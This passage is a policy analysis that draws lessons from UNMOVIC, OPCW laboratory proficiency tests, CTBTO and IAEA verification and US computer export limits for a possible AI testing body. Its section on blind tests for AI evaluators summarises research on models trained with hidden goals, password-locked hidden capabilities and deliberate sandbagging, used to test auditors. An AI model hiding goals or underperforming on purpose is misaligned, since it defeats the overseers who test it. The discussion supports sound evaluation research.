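The size of a roster shows how many people have completed the training, but not how many could leave their jobs and travel next month or how much they remember. Members of UNMOVIC's advisory board, the College of Commissioners, discussed this problem after more of the expert staff resigned. UN News, in *Iraq*, quotes the concern that trained experts, "once dispersed, were difficult to reassemble at short notice".

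### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

When Iraq admitted the inspectors in November 2002, UNMOVIC could draw on this pool at once. About two months later, it had more than 100 inspectors in the country, who had carried out hundreds of inspections, including some at presidential palaces that had been off limits to earlier inspectors. It could hardly have moved so fast if it had only started recruiting that autumn, because the training course alone took a month.

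The results are harder to assess. The *Twelfth Quarterly Report of the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (28 February 2003) described the disarmament results as "very limited so far". About a week later, UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors, according to a transcript published by Al-Bab. By then, a shortage of trained people was apparently not the main obstacle.

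Iraq's declarations were also hard to verify. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* explains that Iraq claimed to have destroyed all its banned weapons but never adequately accounted for them or proved that they were gone. Inspectors can confirm that a declared missile exists by visiting it, but to confirm that a missing one no longer exists, they need documents, remains or witnesses, which may not have survived.

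The inspectors' work on the Al-Samoud 2 missile produced a clearer result. The Security Council had banned Iraq from having missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and Iraq itself declared that several test flights had gone further. Iraqi officials still argued that the missile fell within the limit. According to UNMOVIC (2003), inspectors visited many sites to evaluate the programme and established that Iraq had imported about 380 engines outside the UN's import controls. It had also widened the missile from 500 to 760 millimetres. The cross-section of a tube grows with the square of its diameter, so each metre of the new missile had

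(760 / 500)² ≈ 2.3

times the volume of the old one and could hold correspondingly more fuel.

In February 2003, UNMOVIC asked an international panel of experts to calculate the missile's range. The panel concluded that it could exceed the limit, UNMOVIC declared the missile prohibited, and Iraq agreed to destroy it. Iraq had not finished doing so by 17 March, shortly before the inspectors withdrew and the United States and its allies invaded.

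The inspectors had found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons by then. The US-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country after the invasion and did not find any either, so the inspectors' failure to find stockpiles does not count against their training. But they had less than four months in Iraq and could not resolve enough of the open questions to convince the governments that favoured war.

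### Closing UNMOVIC

UNMOVIC continued to exist for four years after the invasion. In May 2003 the Security Council announced that it would revisit the mandate, but its members could not agree on how to end it. According to *Update Report No. 10* from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, UNMOVIC kept sending regular reports but had no substantial functions.

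The staff still found work to do. They investigated what had happened to equipment looted from Iraqi weapons sites and found material from those sites in Jordan and the Netherlands (Security Council Report, 2006). They wrote up lessons from the inspections and presented some early ones to the College of Commissioners (UNMOVIC, 2005). They also reconsidered the monitoring procedures, because small quantities of a chemical or biological agent might attract a terrorist group even if they were of little use to an army.

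UNMOVIC's final report counted 350 trained experts from more than 50 countries on its roster, according to UN News, and suggested that the world could benefit from preserving their expertise. Council members had discussed keeping at least the roster, but they disagreed about that too. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, wanted a permanent inspection commission and warned that the expertise would otherwise scatter. It argued that the UN would then have to depend in the next crisis on inspectors lent by governments, who would have uneven training and no experience of working together.

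The Security Council ended UNMOVIC's mandate in June 2007 with Resolution 1762. It asked the Secretary-General to find a place for the archives and keep the sensitive weapons information in them under strict control. It did not create a permanent commission, so the people on the roster kept their skills but lost the organisation that had trained them and could deploy them. The archives and written lessons could outlast UNMOVIC, but for good reason outsiders cannot freely consult the most sensitive parts.

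The dispute over the closing resolution also showed that experienced inspectors cannot confirm another team's conclusions without access to its evidence. The United States and the United Kingdom wanted the resolution to mention the Iraq Survey Group's findings. Russia objected that UNMOVIC had not seen the material behind them and preferred a final report from UNMOVIC.

### Skills that last and knowledge that ages

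Part of what the Iraq inspectors knew became outdated quickly. Detailed knowledge of a factory is of little use once looters have emptied it, and the monitoring procedures had to change when the likely threat shifted from a state to small groups. At the test-ban secretariat in Vienna, analysts have had to learn new programs as the data centre rebuilds its software, and engineers who know the first xenon detectors well must learn how the newer ones work.

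Other skills depend less on the equipment. An inspector who has learned to check a missile declaration against import records, test flights and the missile's dimensions could do the same for another missile in another country. A seismologist who can tell an explosion from an earthquake needs training to use a new program, but not to understand the signal. Skill in interviewing witnesses and tracking where a document or sample came from probably lasts too. There is less direct evidence for this, and people who never practise these skills are likely to get worse at them.

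A larger share of what AI testers know probably goes out of date. Someone who learned two years ago how to connect a model to a set of tools would have to learn much of it again. The skill of judging whether a developer's account of a model fits the test records should last longer. It resembles the inspectors' work on the Al-Samoud 2, but it still requires some current knowledge, because a tester who doesn't know what recent models can do may not notice that a score is suspiciously low.

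Practice matters at least as much as the kind of knowledge staff have. Test-ban analysts practise every day, whereas UNMOVIC relied on courses before November 2002 and had no inspections after March 2003. An interim AI body could give its staff real work from the start if developers give it models to test.

### Rotation or long service

The OPCW's member states limited staff to seven years of service to prevent them from abusing contract extensions, keep the secretariat from becoming bureaucratic and make sure that qualified people were always available. The director-general replied that the limit would leave the organisation with less expertise and make it spend more on recruitment and training. He proposed a limit of nine years, with extensions where unavoidable, but the states insisted on seven.

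The two additional years would have made a modest difference. If everyone stays until the limit of T years and each newcomer takes L years to learn the job, the share of staff still learning at any time is

L / T

If a job takes a year to learn, about 14% of the staff would be learning it at any given time under a seven-year limit, 11% under a nine-year limit and 5% if people stayed for twenty years. For jobs that take three years to learn, the figures would be 43%, 33% and 15%. The loss of trained staff time from rotation therefore depends heavily on how long the job takes to learn, and a single limit for all professional staff doesn't reflect this.

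Rotation has advantages that this calculation leaves out. It opens posts to people from more countries, which matters because the test-ban commission's members regularly debate how fairly the staff represent them. People who leave can also take their experience to a national data centre or a ministry and make better use of the commission's findings there. At an AI body, some newcomers would also arrive from laboratories or universities with more recent knowledge than the people they replace.

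But a tester who must leave after a few years also has to think about the next job, which in AI may well be with a company whose models the tester has examined. That could make some testers reluctant to offend a future employer. Such moves also put trade secrets at risk. The test-ban commission forbids its staff to disclose or exploit confidential information even after they leave, and an AI body would need a rule at least as strict. Such a rule protects documents better than it protects general know-how, which testers inevitably take with them.

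The case for long service is strongest for the few people who understand how the whole system fits together or remember why it works as it does. An interim body could give them longer contracts and rotate the specialists whose knowledge dates fastest. It could also start its first employees on contracts of different lengths, so that they don't all leave in the same year. A roster of outside experts would help with surges of work, as it did in Iraq, as long as the body calls them in often enough to check who is still available and able to do the job. UNMOVIC had far more trained people on its roster than at headquarters, but it needed the headquarters staff to plan the courses, keep the records and send the experts out.

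## Chemical weapons laboratories and repeated qualification

UNMOVIC's roster recorded who had once completed a course. The chemical weapons organisation, the OPCW, also relies on outsiders, but it tests them regularly. When its inspectors bring back samples from a factory, a storage depot or the scene of a suspected attack, the OPCW can send the samples to independent laboratories around the world. Only laboratories it has designated can receive them, and to stay designated, they normally have to take a blind test every calendar year.

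### Tests before the convention took effect

Laboratories began practising while the chemical weapons convention was still under negotiation. Finland coordinated round-robin tests, in which an organiser sends the same material to every participant and compares their results. Laboratories from 15 countries took part in one such test on simulated samples from a military facility, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *International Interlaboratory Comparison (Round-Robin) Test for the Verification of Chemical Disarmament*.

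The convention's preparatory commission started work in February 1993 with about $1.8 million for its first three months. In June its experts recommended regular proficiency tests for a network of approved laboratories, coordinated by the OPCW's own laboratory, according to the OPCW's *Index of Official Documents of the Preparatory Commission*. The commission's secretariat then ran its own comparisons between laboratories, beginning with the one described in *Interlaboratory comparison test coordinated by the Provisional Technical Secretariat*. The commission's funding was uncertain, and in July 1994 nearly half the members had still not paid their 1993 contributions.

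One international trial used rubber, paint and two soil samples, which an inspector might take from a building and its grounds. In *Identification of compounds relevant to the chemical weapons convention*, Söderström, Björk and colleagues (1996) separated the mixtures by gas chromatography, then identified the compounds with mass spectrometry, which weighs the fragments of a molecule, and infrared spectroscopy, which measures the infrared light the molecule absorbs.

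By the time the convention took effect on 29 April 1997, the commission had written a scoring procedure and held the first official test. In December 1996 it had authorised a working group to approve a protocol transferring the commission's assets, liabilities, records and functions to the OPCW. The member states adopted the conditions for designating laboratories on 22 May 1997. By November, the OPCW had evaluated the third official test.

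The commission drafted the scoring procedure in February 1996, and the OPCW's *Revised Standard Operating Procedure for Evaluation of the Results* replaced it in 1998. But much of the old text survived, and many of the additions were interpretations that evaluators had already been using. The Dutch and Finnish institutes that helped with the revision had evaluated the first and third official tests and were to evaluate the fourth, so people who knew how to apply the procedure also stayed involved.

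### A proficiency test step by step

The 58th official test ran from October 2025 to March 2026. A South Korean laboratory prepared the samples by adding seven chemicals, and a Spanish one evaluated the answers, according to the OPCW (2026). None of the seven was a chemical weapon, but they included thiodiglycol, which forms when mustard gas reacts with water and can show that the gas was once present. The two assisting laboratories could not take the test themselves, but each received an A for doing its job properly.

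Participants get a scenario and a timetable but must work out which chemicals the organisers added. Each sample comes with a blank, the same material without the added chemicals, which helps a laboratory notice contamination. Participants have 15 days to analyse everything and report. In WiredGov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*, a scientist from the British defence laboratory describes this as a stressful time of long hours and weekend work.

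Under the 1998 procedure, a laboratory must identify each chemical with at least two different techniques, and two kinds of mass spectrometer count as only one. It must attach its data and show an unbroken chain of evidence from the sample to the result. The evaluators see a code instead of the laboratory's name, and every laboratory must report in English so that its language does not identify it. After the deadline, the evaluators may not accept corrections or ask what a laboratory meant. A laboratory that reports a chemical that is not in the sample and could not have formed there fails the criteria and gets no score. The OPCW has revised the procedure since 1998, most recently in April 2025.

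In the 58th test, participants earned an A for identifying all seven chemicals, a B for six, a C for four or five, and a D for three or fewer. The table groups the 25 regular participants by their status after the test.

| Grade | Designated laboratories | Other laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 2 |

Most of the lost marks were for weak evidence. The 25 laboratories could have earned credit for 175 identifications, seven each, and they lost credit for 28. In 23 of these cases, the laboratory had reported the right chemical without enough data to prove it. The Hungarian military's laboratory reported all seven chemicals but received a D because the evaluators found its data insufficient for every one.

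OPCW staff discuss the preliminary results with the participants, who then have two weeks to comment. Any laboratory that made a mistake must explain the cause and what it has done about it before it can enter the next test.

The scheme grades laboratories on their results and evidence, and largely lets them choose their methods. Recommended procedures for preparing samples have existed since 1994, but a laboratory can use another if it describes it in detail or cites a validated one. The laboratory can identify a chemical by comparing it with a pure standard or a database, or by working out its structure from the measurements. A laboratory can therefore replace its instruments without asking the member states to agree on a new method.

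### Gaining and losing official status

To become designated, a laboratory needs accreditation under an international quality standard. It must also have taken part in at least three of the last five tests and have succeeded in its last three. Three A's, or two A's and a B, count as success. If a designated laboratory later performs badly, the OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its designation, and in either case stops sending it real samples. A chemical laboratory must requalify even if nothing about it has changed, whereas the test-ban commission revalidates a monitoring station after a significant change.

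The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries as of March 2026, and four of the laboratories were suspended. The OPCW does not name the four, but its published grades suggest they are one each in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. All four received a C in the 57th test. The Indian, Japanese and Romanian laboratories improved to a B in the 58th, but that did not make up for their two previous poor results. The Polish laboratory took the 58th test as an unscored trial participant and got all seven chemicals right.

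These figures are for environmental samples such as soil. The OPCW has a separate testing programme for biomedical samples, and laboratories can take part in one or both. OPCW (2025) sets out the schedules.

In one earlier test, 19 of 22 laboratories earned an A, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*. In the 58th test, only 12 of 25 did. The lower share does not show that the network has become worse, because nearly half of the regular participants were not designated, and those laboratories received all the C's and D's.

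Three tests are a small sample, and some laboratories will qualify through luck. If a laboratory has a probability p of earning an A each time and otherwise gets a B, its chance of a successful record over three tests is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If test results are independent, a laboratory that earns an A nine times out of ten has about a 97% chance of earning at least two As in three tests. The chance falls to 78% for a laboratory that earns an A seven times out of ten, and to 50% for one that does so half the time. Repeated testing therefore makes it harder for a weaker laboratory to stay on the list.

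### New agents after the Salisbury poisoning

In March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok in Salisbury, England. Novichok nerve agents were not on the convention's lists of controlled chemicals. British scientists identified the agent, and the UK asked the OPCW for an independent check. OPCW inspectors took their own samples and sent them to designated laboratories, which confirmed the British identification by mid-April.

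Russia's foreign minister then claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found BZ, an incapacitating agent. The OPCW's director-general replied that a chemical used to make BZ had been in a control sample, which the OPCW had sent with the real ones as a routine quality check. The laboratories were therefore taking a small blind test while they worked on the case.

Changing the convention's lists of chemicals took longer. On 27 November 2019 the member states adopted two decisions that added Novichok agents and some other chemicals, the first additions since the convention took effect. A single entry can cover a family of related molecules. The 2024 edition of the OPCW's handbook includes 84 newly listed chemicals, according to the *Handbook on Chemicals* page of NACWC, India's national authority for the convention.

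The OPCW also maintains a database of reference measurements that laboratories and inspectors can compare with their own. Its Executive Council approved data on the new additions on 8 March 2022, four years after the poisoning, and the OPCW (2022) released the data that May. In September 2025 the reviewing experts accepted mass spectra for 29 chemicals under just one of the new entries, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Sixtieth Meeting of the Validation Group* (2025).

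The review is slow partly because specialists in each technique must reach a consensus before the director-general can ask the Council to approve the data (OPCW, 2024). Data on unlisted chemicals can wait much longer. Some of the measurements that the experts re-examined in 2025 first came before them at their 22nd to 30th meetings, which would be 15 to 19 years earlier at the current rate of two meetings a year. Inspectors also need the inspected state's consent to use data on unlisted chemicals during an inspection (OPCW, 2026).

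The designated laboratories could identify the Salisbury agent long before the Council approved the new reference data. They had qualified by identifying unknown chemicals and proving their findings, a skill that was also useful for a substance outside the lists.

It helps less with substances that need different techniques, such as ricin, a protein far larger than a nerve-agent molecule. The OPCW held seven exercises and one trial test on biological toxins between 2016 and 2024, and a second trial, on ricin, ended in March 2026 (OPCW 2026). Laboratories earned 23 A's and only three lower grades in the first trial (OPCW 2025), so many seem to have the skill, but after ten years of preparation the tests were still trials.

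### Blind tests for AI evaluators

An AI testing body could qualify evaluators in a similar way. It would give an unfamiliar model to a national institute or a private testing company, and the evaluator would report what it found and keep its official status only if it was right often enough. But the organisers of a chemical test know the right answer because they put the chemicals into the sample, whereas nobody has a complete answer key for a frontier model, including the company that trained it.

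Chemists have a similar problem when they try to find out how or where someone made a chemical weapon. The OPCW's advisers on chemical forensics have noted that this work lacks reliable reference data (OPCW, 2025).

AI researchers can create part of an answer key by training a model to have a particular property. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal. They taught it about supposed flaws in reward models, which developers often use to score another model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it then exploited others too, which suggested that it had acquired a general goal of getting high scores from reward models.

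Four teams examined the model without knowing the goal. Three found it, using methods that included searching the training data, questioning the model and analysing its internal workings. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, failed. Four teams are too few to show much about which method is best, but the result suggests that an evaluator's official status should specify the access it had during the test.

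Other researchers have hidden a model's abilities instead of its goals. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. An organiser can measure the model's performance with the password, then see how much of that performance an evaluator recovers without the password. This is probably the closest AI researchers have come to injecting a known amount of xenon into a detector. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden ability.

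It is harder to tell whether a model is hiding anything at all. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team train five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify them. Training on a single correct demonstration brought out the underperforming models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the others too, so it could raise false alarms.

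These were research experiments, and the AI institutes' joint exercises have compared testing methods without licensing anyone. An official scheme would have to deal with several differences from chemistry. If evaluators only had to say whether a model was hiding something, guessing would give them a one-in-eight chance of being right about three models in a row. A scheme could make guessing much less useful by asking what the model was hiding and requiring evidence from two independent methods, as the OPCW does for chemicals.

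False positives would be harder to score. The organisers of a chemical test know what is in the blank and can work out what might form in the sample, so they can usually tell when a laboratory has reported something that isn't there. A model with one planted property will have many others that nobody planted, and an evaluator who reports an unexpected problem may be right. The organisers would have to investigate such reports before marking them as errors.

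How well evaluators find planted properties may also be a poor guide to how well they find those that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, and found that how hard a behaviour was to discover depended heavily on how they had trained it into the model. A qualification test would therefore need models trained in several ways, and evaluators who passed might still miss a problem that arose in some other way.

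The OPCW's timetable would also be too slow. It holds two environmental tests a year, so a laboratory needs more than a year to complete three, even if it enters every one. An AI evaluator qualifying at that pace would have proved itself partly on outdated models. The testing body could instead include models with known properties among evaluators' real assignments, much as the OPCW sent a control sample with the samples from Salisbury. It would have to keep producing these test models from current models, and evaluators must not be able to tell them from real assignments.

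## Legal authority when the technology moves: three designs

The OPCW's designated laboratories identified the Salisbury nerve agent within about six weeks, but member states took twenty months to add it to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists. A rule that names a particular substance or machine goes out of date when people start using a different one, and governments then have to agree on a change. An AI testing body's rules could need such a change several times a year.

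Drafters have tried three ways to keep legal authority current as technology changes. The test-ban commission's agreements with host countries leave equipment details to separate manuals. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has broad authority that also covers some new techniques. US officials controlled exports of computers above a numerical speed threshold and raised the threshold as computers improved.

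### Agreements with countries that host test-ban stations

The countries that host test-ban stations own and operate them, but the treaty places the network under the authority of the international secretariat. Each of the 89 host countries is therefore supposed to sign a facility agreement with the commission. CTBTO's *Facility Agreements* explains that a country that signs one agrees to cooperate in building, running and upgrading its stations even before the treaty takes effect.

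The commission adopted a model text in 1998. Under the version in CTBTO's *Draft Agreement/Arrangement Between the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (2022), the host country lets the commission's teams in and gives them the same legal protections as UN staff. It charges the commission no direct taxes and no customs duties on its equipment. It also keeps the station secure, calibrates the instruments, sends the data to Vienna and reports faults.

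The host keeps some control. The two sides must consult at least 14 days before a team arrives, and the host can refuse individual team members or inspect their equipment to check that the work requires it. If the two sides cannot settle a dispute, either can ask the commission for advice and assistance, but the agreement does not provide for a court or arbitrator.

The agreement requires the host to run and calibrate the station according to operational manuals that the commission adopts, and to send data in the format the station's manual specifies. It does not name a make of seismometer or a method of detecting xenon. Suppose the commission wants to replace an old xenon detector with a new type. Its experts and member states first decide whether the new type is good enough and revise the manual if necessary. The commission and the host then agree on a list of equipment and on how the team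 will enter the station and make the change. The host clears the detector through customs and owns it as soon as it enters the country. Nobody has to renegotiate the agreement, although the host has had several chances to object.

The treaty works in a similar way. Its text, which the CTBTO publishes, lets states introduce new monitoring technologies by amending the treaty or, where appropriate, by changing the manuals. Once the treaty is in force, two-thirds of its executive council can approve a change to a manual, and moving a station will not require a full amendment if the states directly affected agree. Until the treaty takes effect, the commission can adopt manuals only provisionally, and the first conference of the treaty's members will have to approve them.

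### Missing agreements

At the end of 2025, 50 of the 89 host countries had signed an agreement and 42 agreements were in force, according to the CTBTO. Côte d'Ivoire became the 51st signatory in March 2026. The 38 countries that have not signed, including China, Germany, Japan and the United States, host 39% of the network's stations and laboratories.

Sixteen of the agreements took effect on the day they were signed, but Israel's took more than nine years, and Sri Lanka's, signed in June 2000, is still not in force. Only three host countries have signed since the beginning of 2016, and at that rate the commission would need more than a century to sign agreements with the rest.

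CTBTO's *National Implementation Measures* (2012) reports that where a country had no agreement in force, or no national laws to carry it out, shipments of repaired or replacement equipment were delayed by several months to more than a year, and stations lost data in the meantime. Auditors calculated in 2010 that the commission had spent $2.9 million on taxes since 1998. Its requests for refunds rarely succeeded. Some broken equipment was scrapped because the host country would not let the commission send it abroad for repair or because the export charges were too high. The secretariat tried to get around these obstacles by declaring equipment as a donation to the host government or asking the UN Development Programme for help, with mixed results.

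The commission has still managed to build most of the network. Countries without a signed agreement host about 130 of its 337 stations and laboratories. Only 30 of the 337 lack certification, so those countries must host at least 100 certified facilities. In 2001 the commission's members agreed that it was legally unsound to keep paying for certified stations without any legal arrangement, and they allowed interim exchanges of letters. Some of these letters express little more than the host's willingness to let work begin. A country can evidently get into the habit of cooperating on a weak legal basis, but the commission has less to rely on if that country changes its mind.

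The agreements are also meant to remain in force during the change from the interim body to the permanent organisation. Almost all of those in force in 2012 were to last until the host concluded a new agreement with the permanent organisation. The first conference of member states would still have to agree that the organisation takes over the old agreements in the meantime. By 2012, the secretariat had used the model text for 14 years and thought it needed improvement before the permanent organisation adopted it.

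An interim AI body could make similar agreements with the countries where leading developers are based. Each agreement would cover matters such as entry, confidentiality and the handling of results, and a manual would describe the tests. A new seismometer records the same ground motion as the old one, but a new AI test may require deeper access to a model. It may need the model's weights (the numbers set by training that determine how it behaves), when earlier tests needed only its answers. A government could reasonably regard this as a new obligation and refuse to accept it as a change to the manual. Each agreement would therefore have to specify the deepest access testers may have, and the manual could vary the tests within that limit.

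### The IAEA after Iraq

The IAEA has comprehensive safeguards agreements with many countries, based on a standard text from the early 1970s. Each country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the accounts. Iraq had such an agreement, but after the 1991 Gulf War it emerged that the country had been pursuing several routes to a nuclear weapon, at both declared and undeclared sites. The Acronym Institute estimates that Iraq might have produced a weapon in late 1993. Inspectors who only checked declared material could not have uncovered the whole programme.

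From 1992 the member states on the IAEA's board confirmed that the agency should check whether countries' declarations were complete as well as correct. They did not need a new treaty for this, because the existing agreements already covered all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities. But the agency needed better ways to look for undeclared activities, and in December 1993 its secretariat proposed a two-year programme, called 93+2, to develop them.

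In June 1995 the secretariat divided the new measures into two parts by their legal basis, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1996). Part 1 contained measures the secretariat thought it could take under its existing agreements. Part 2 contained measures that needed additional authority, which each country would grant by accepting a separate protocol.

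Environmental sampling appeared in both parts. Kuhn and Fischer's *Environmental Sampling Information* explains that the method assumes every nuclear process releases some material, however well the equipment is sealed. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory checks it for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. If a plant has declared that it enriches uranium only for power-station fuel, a particle of weapons-grade uranium suggests that the declaration is false or that the particle came from somewhere else.

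Under Part 1, inspectors could take samples in places they already had the right to enter. They began in early 1996 with enrichment plants and hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material. The agency wrote guidelines, chose facilities and consulted governments. It also equipped a clean laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, to keep stray dust from contaminating the samples. About 100 inspectors were due to have taken a sampling course by the end of September 1996.

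The agency needed the additional authority in Part 2 to take the same kind of sample elsewhere. Its inspectors could use the same cloths and laboratory, but existing agreements did not give them the right to enter. The secretariat circulated two discussion drafts and then a formal proposal in May 1996, and representatives of 61 countries began reviewing the text in July. The board approved the model Additional Protocol in May 1997, as Lu reports in *The IAEA Strengthened International Safeguards Systems* (2015). The protocol allows the agency to collect samples beyond declared locations when it considers this necessary, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening measures*.

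The agency therefore started sampling at declared sites about five years after the discoveries in Iraq, and had a model protocol for other places about a year later. In practice the head start was longer, because the agency could sample at declared sites under agreements already in force, while the model protocol gave it no new rights until individual countries accepted it. The agency could also introduce other new techniques under the existing agreements. In January 1996, for example, two digital cameras and an electronic seal at a Swiss nuclear store began sending data to Vienna by satellite.

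Governments did not cooperate at once, despite the agency's broad authority. The secretariat had divided the plan into two parts based on its own reading of its powers. The board took note of the plan on the understanding that the secretariat would address governments' concerns and work out the arrangements with them. In December 1995 the agency sent a questionnaire about national systems for tracking nuclear material to 59 countries and two regional systems, and asked for answers by the end of February. It had received 25 answers by the end of July.

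Some governors also found the proposals for Part 2 too burdensome, and the board's chairman asked for strict confidentiality and a balance between the agency's need for access and each country's legitimate interests. The secretariat suggested that countries apply the new measures voluntarily until their protocols took effect. An interim body could ask for the same, since it might learn which procedures work before they become legally binding.

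A treaty on AI testing could follow this example by allowing the body to use any suitable test on the models that countries declare. The body could then adopt better ways of eliciting a model's abilities without amending the treaty, but it would need separate authority to look for undeclared models. Limits on testing would also be harder to set than in the IAEA's case. To take a dust sample, an inspector needs little more than access to the plant, but two AI tests run in the same room can require very different amounts of secret information. Governments might find a clause allowing any suitable test too broad to accept unless it also specified what the testers could see and keep.

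### US limits on computer exports

The United States tried to keep fast computers from countries that might use them to design weapons. It measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, points out that MTOPS measures raw speed but not how well a computer runs a particular program.

In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. It required no licence for tier 1, which consisted mainly of western Europe and Japan, and allowed essentially no exports to tier 4, which included Iran and Iraq. Tier 3 had about 50 countries, including China, India, Israel and Russia. The table's figures from 1996 onwards are the limits above which a civilian buyer in tier 3 needed a US licence. The two earlier figures are the general limits for supercomputers, so the jump in 1996 partly reflects the change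 of system.

| Introduced or announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Reason or occasion | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer | 2 to 3 years |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Faster computers on the market | 23 months |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | New system of country tiers | 42 months |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Rapid change in the computer industry | 7 months |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Rapid change in the computer industry | 6 months |
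| August 2000 | 28,000 | Rapid change in the computer industry | 5 months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Further advances in computing | 12 months |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Foreign supply and faster standard processors | 51 months |

In April 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure, weighted teraflops. Four of the eight limits had lasted a year or less. Between January 1996 and January 2002, the limit for tier 3 rose by a factor of 190,000 / 7,000 ≈ 27. If it had risen steadily, it would have doubled every

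72 months / log₂(27) ≈ 15 months

Officials could have made each limit last longer by setting it further above the speed of ordinary computers. If these computers double in speed every T months and the limit starts out m times as high, they reach it after

T × log₂(m) months

If the speed of ordinary computers doubles every 15 months, they reach a limit set at twice their speed in 15 months and one set at ten times their speed in about 50. But from the start, the higher limit would also have let buyers import machines up to ten times as fast as ordinary ones without a licence.

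The government substantially relaxed the old limit in 2002 because it expected other countries to sell such machines anyway. According to IT World Canada, it told Congress that systems with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would soon be widely available. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for a more thorough analysis of such changes. GAO had also found earlier justifications inadequate, and GAO (2006) concluded that the president's justification of the control threshold for high-performance computers did not fully address the legal requirements.

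The more basic problem was that buyers could get around the limit by connecting slower machines. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that people had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the August 2000 limit. One computing centre in India advertised its clusters even though it was on a US list of buyers suspected of links to weapons programmes. A US weapons laboratory warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security". Government experts and industry representatives also thought MTOPS was no longer a valid measure, partly because it did not account for new processor designs. A technical committee examined three alternatives, but none would have solved the cluster problem.

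The limit may still have caused some inconvenience. Experts at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said that running a cluster was harder than building one, because operators without a vendor's software had to schedule programs and move data by hand. But a determined government could overcome this by hiring more people.

Even the official numbers changed at different times. In August 2000 the government raised the licence limit immediately, but the level at which exporters had to notify it of a sale stayed at 12,500 MTOPS until the following February. International limits took longer to change. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, revised their list in December 2002, and the United States put the revision into its own rules a year later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update*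 (2003). A number in an AI treaty that all members had to change together would probably take even longer to update.

### Training-compute thresholds for AI

Some AI rules use a similar threshold, but they count the total operations used to train a model instead of the operations a machine can perform each second. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until the next president revoked it in January 2025. California adopted the 10^26 threshold in a law later that year.

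The amount of computation is only a rough guide to risk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses it as a stand-in because researchers do not yet know how to define safe development well enough for a treaty. It is useful because officials can apply it before anyone has tested the model, or even before training starts.

Limits on computer exports had to rise mainly because machines got faster, but two trends affect training thresholds. As chips become cheaper, more developers can afford to cross a fixed threshold, including some whose models are no longer remarkable. Better training methods also let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations, so a model with dangerous abilities may stay below the threshold. Raising the threshold would address the first problem but make the second worse.

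If better methods make training g times as efficient each year, a performance level that takes C operations today will take this many after t years:

C / g^t

The table shows what this would mean for three illustrative values of g. The values span a wide range because efficiency gains depend on the kind of model and on what one measures.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time for a 10^26 model to become possible with 10^25 | Operations needed after four years to match a 10^25 model |
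|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 6 × 10^23 |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1 × 10^23 |
| 10 times | 1 year | 1 × 10^21 |

A treaty that fixed its computation threshold at signature could miss the models it was meant to cover by the time it took effect. The chemical weapons convention took four years to come into force. If efficiency improved threefold each year, a developer could match a model at the 10^25 threshold with about one-eightieth of the computation after four years. If it improved tenfold each year, the computation needed would fall to 10^21, the lowest threshold in any of the plans that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed.

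Miotti and Wasil's yearly review of the threshold would have been too slow for three of the computer export limits, which lasted between five and seven months. Reviews every couple of months, as Heim and Koessler suggest, could keep up, but states would be unlikely to want to negotiate that often, so they could let a technical committee adjust the threshold within agreed bounds. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold and can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. An interim AI body could likewise use a threshold to decide which models to examine first, as long as it could also examine a smaller model when it had good reason to.

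The trick of connecting many slower machines has a counterpart in AI too. Developers can spread one training run across several data centres, so that no single one looks large enough to break the rule. Scher and Thiergart give the example of sites with about 5,000 chips each. Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40% of that capacity. One such site would reach 10^25 operations in

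10^25 / (5,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) = 5 million seconds

which is about 58 days. Ten sites working together at the same efficiency could reach 10^26 in the same time. Connections between sites would slow them down in practice, but inspectors who visited only the largest data centres could miss a serious violation.

### Verifying chips and data centres

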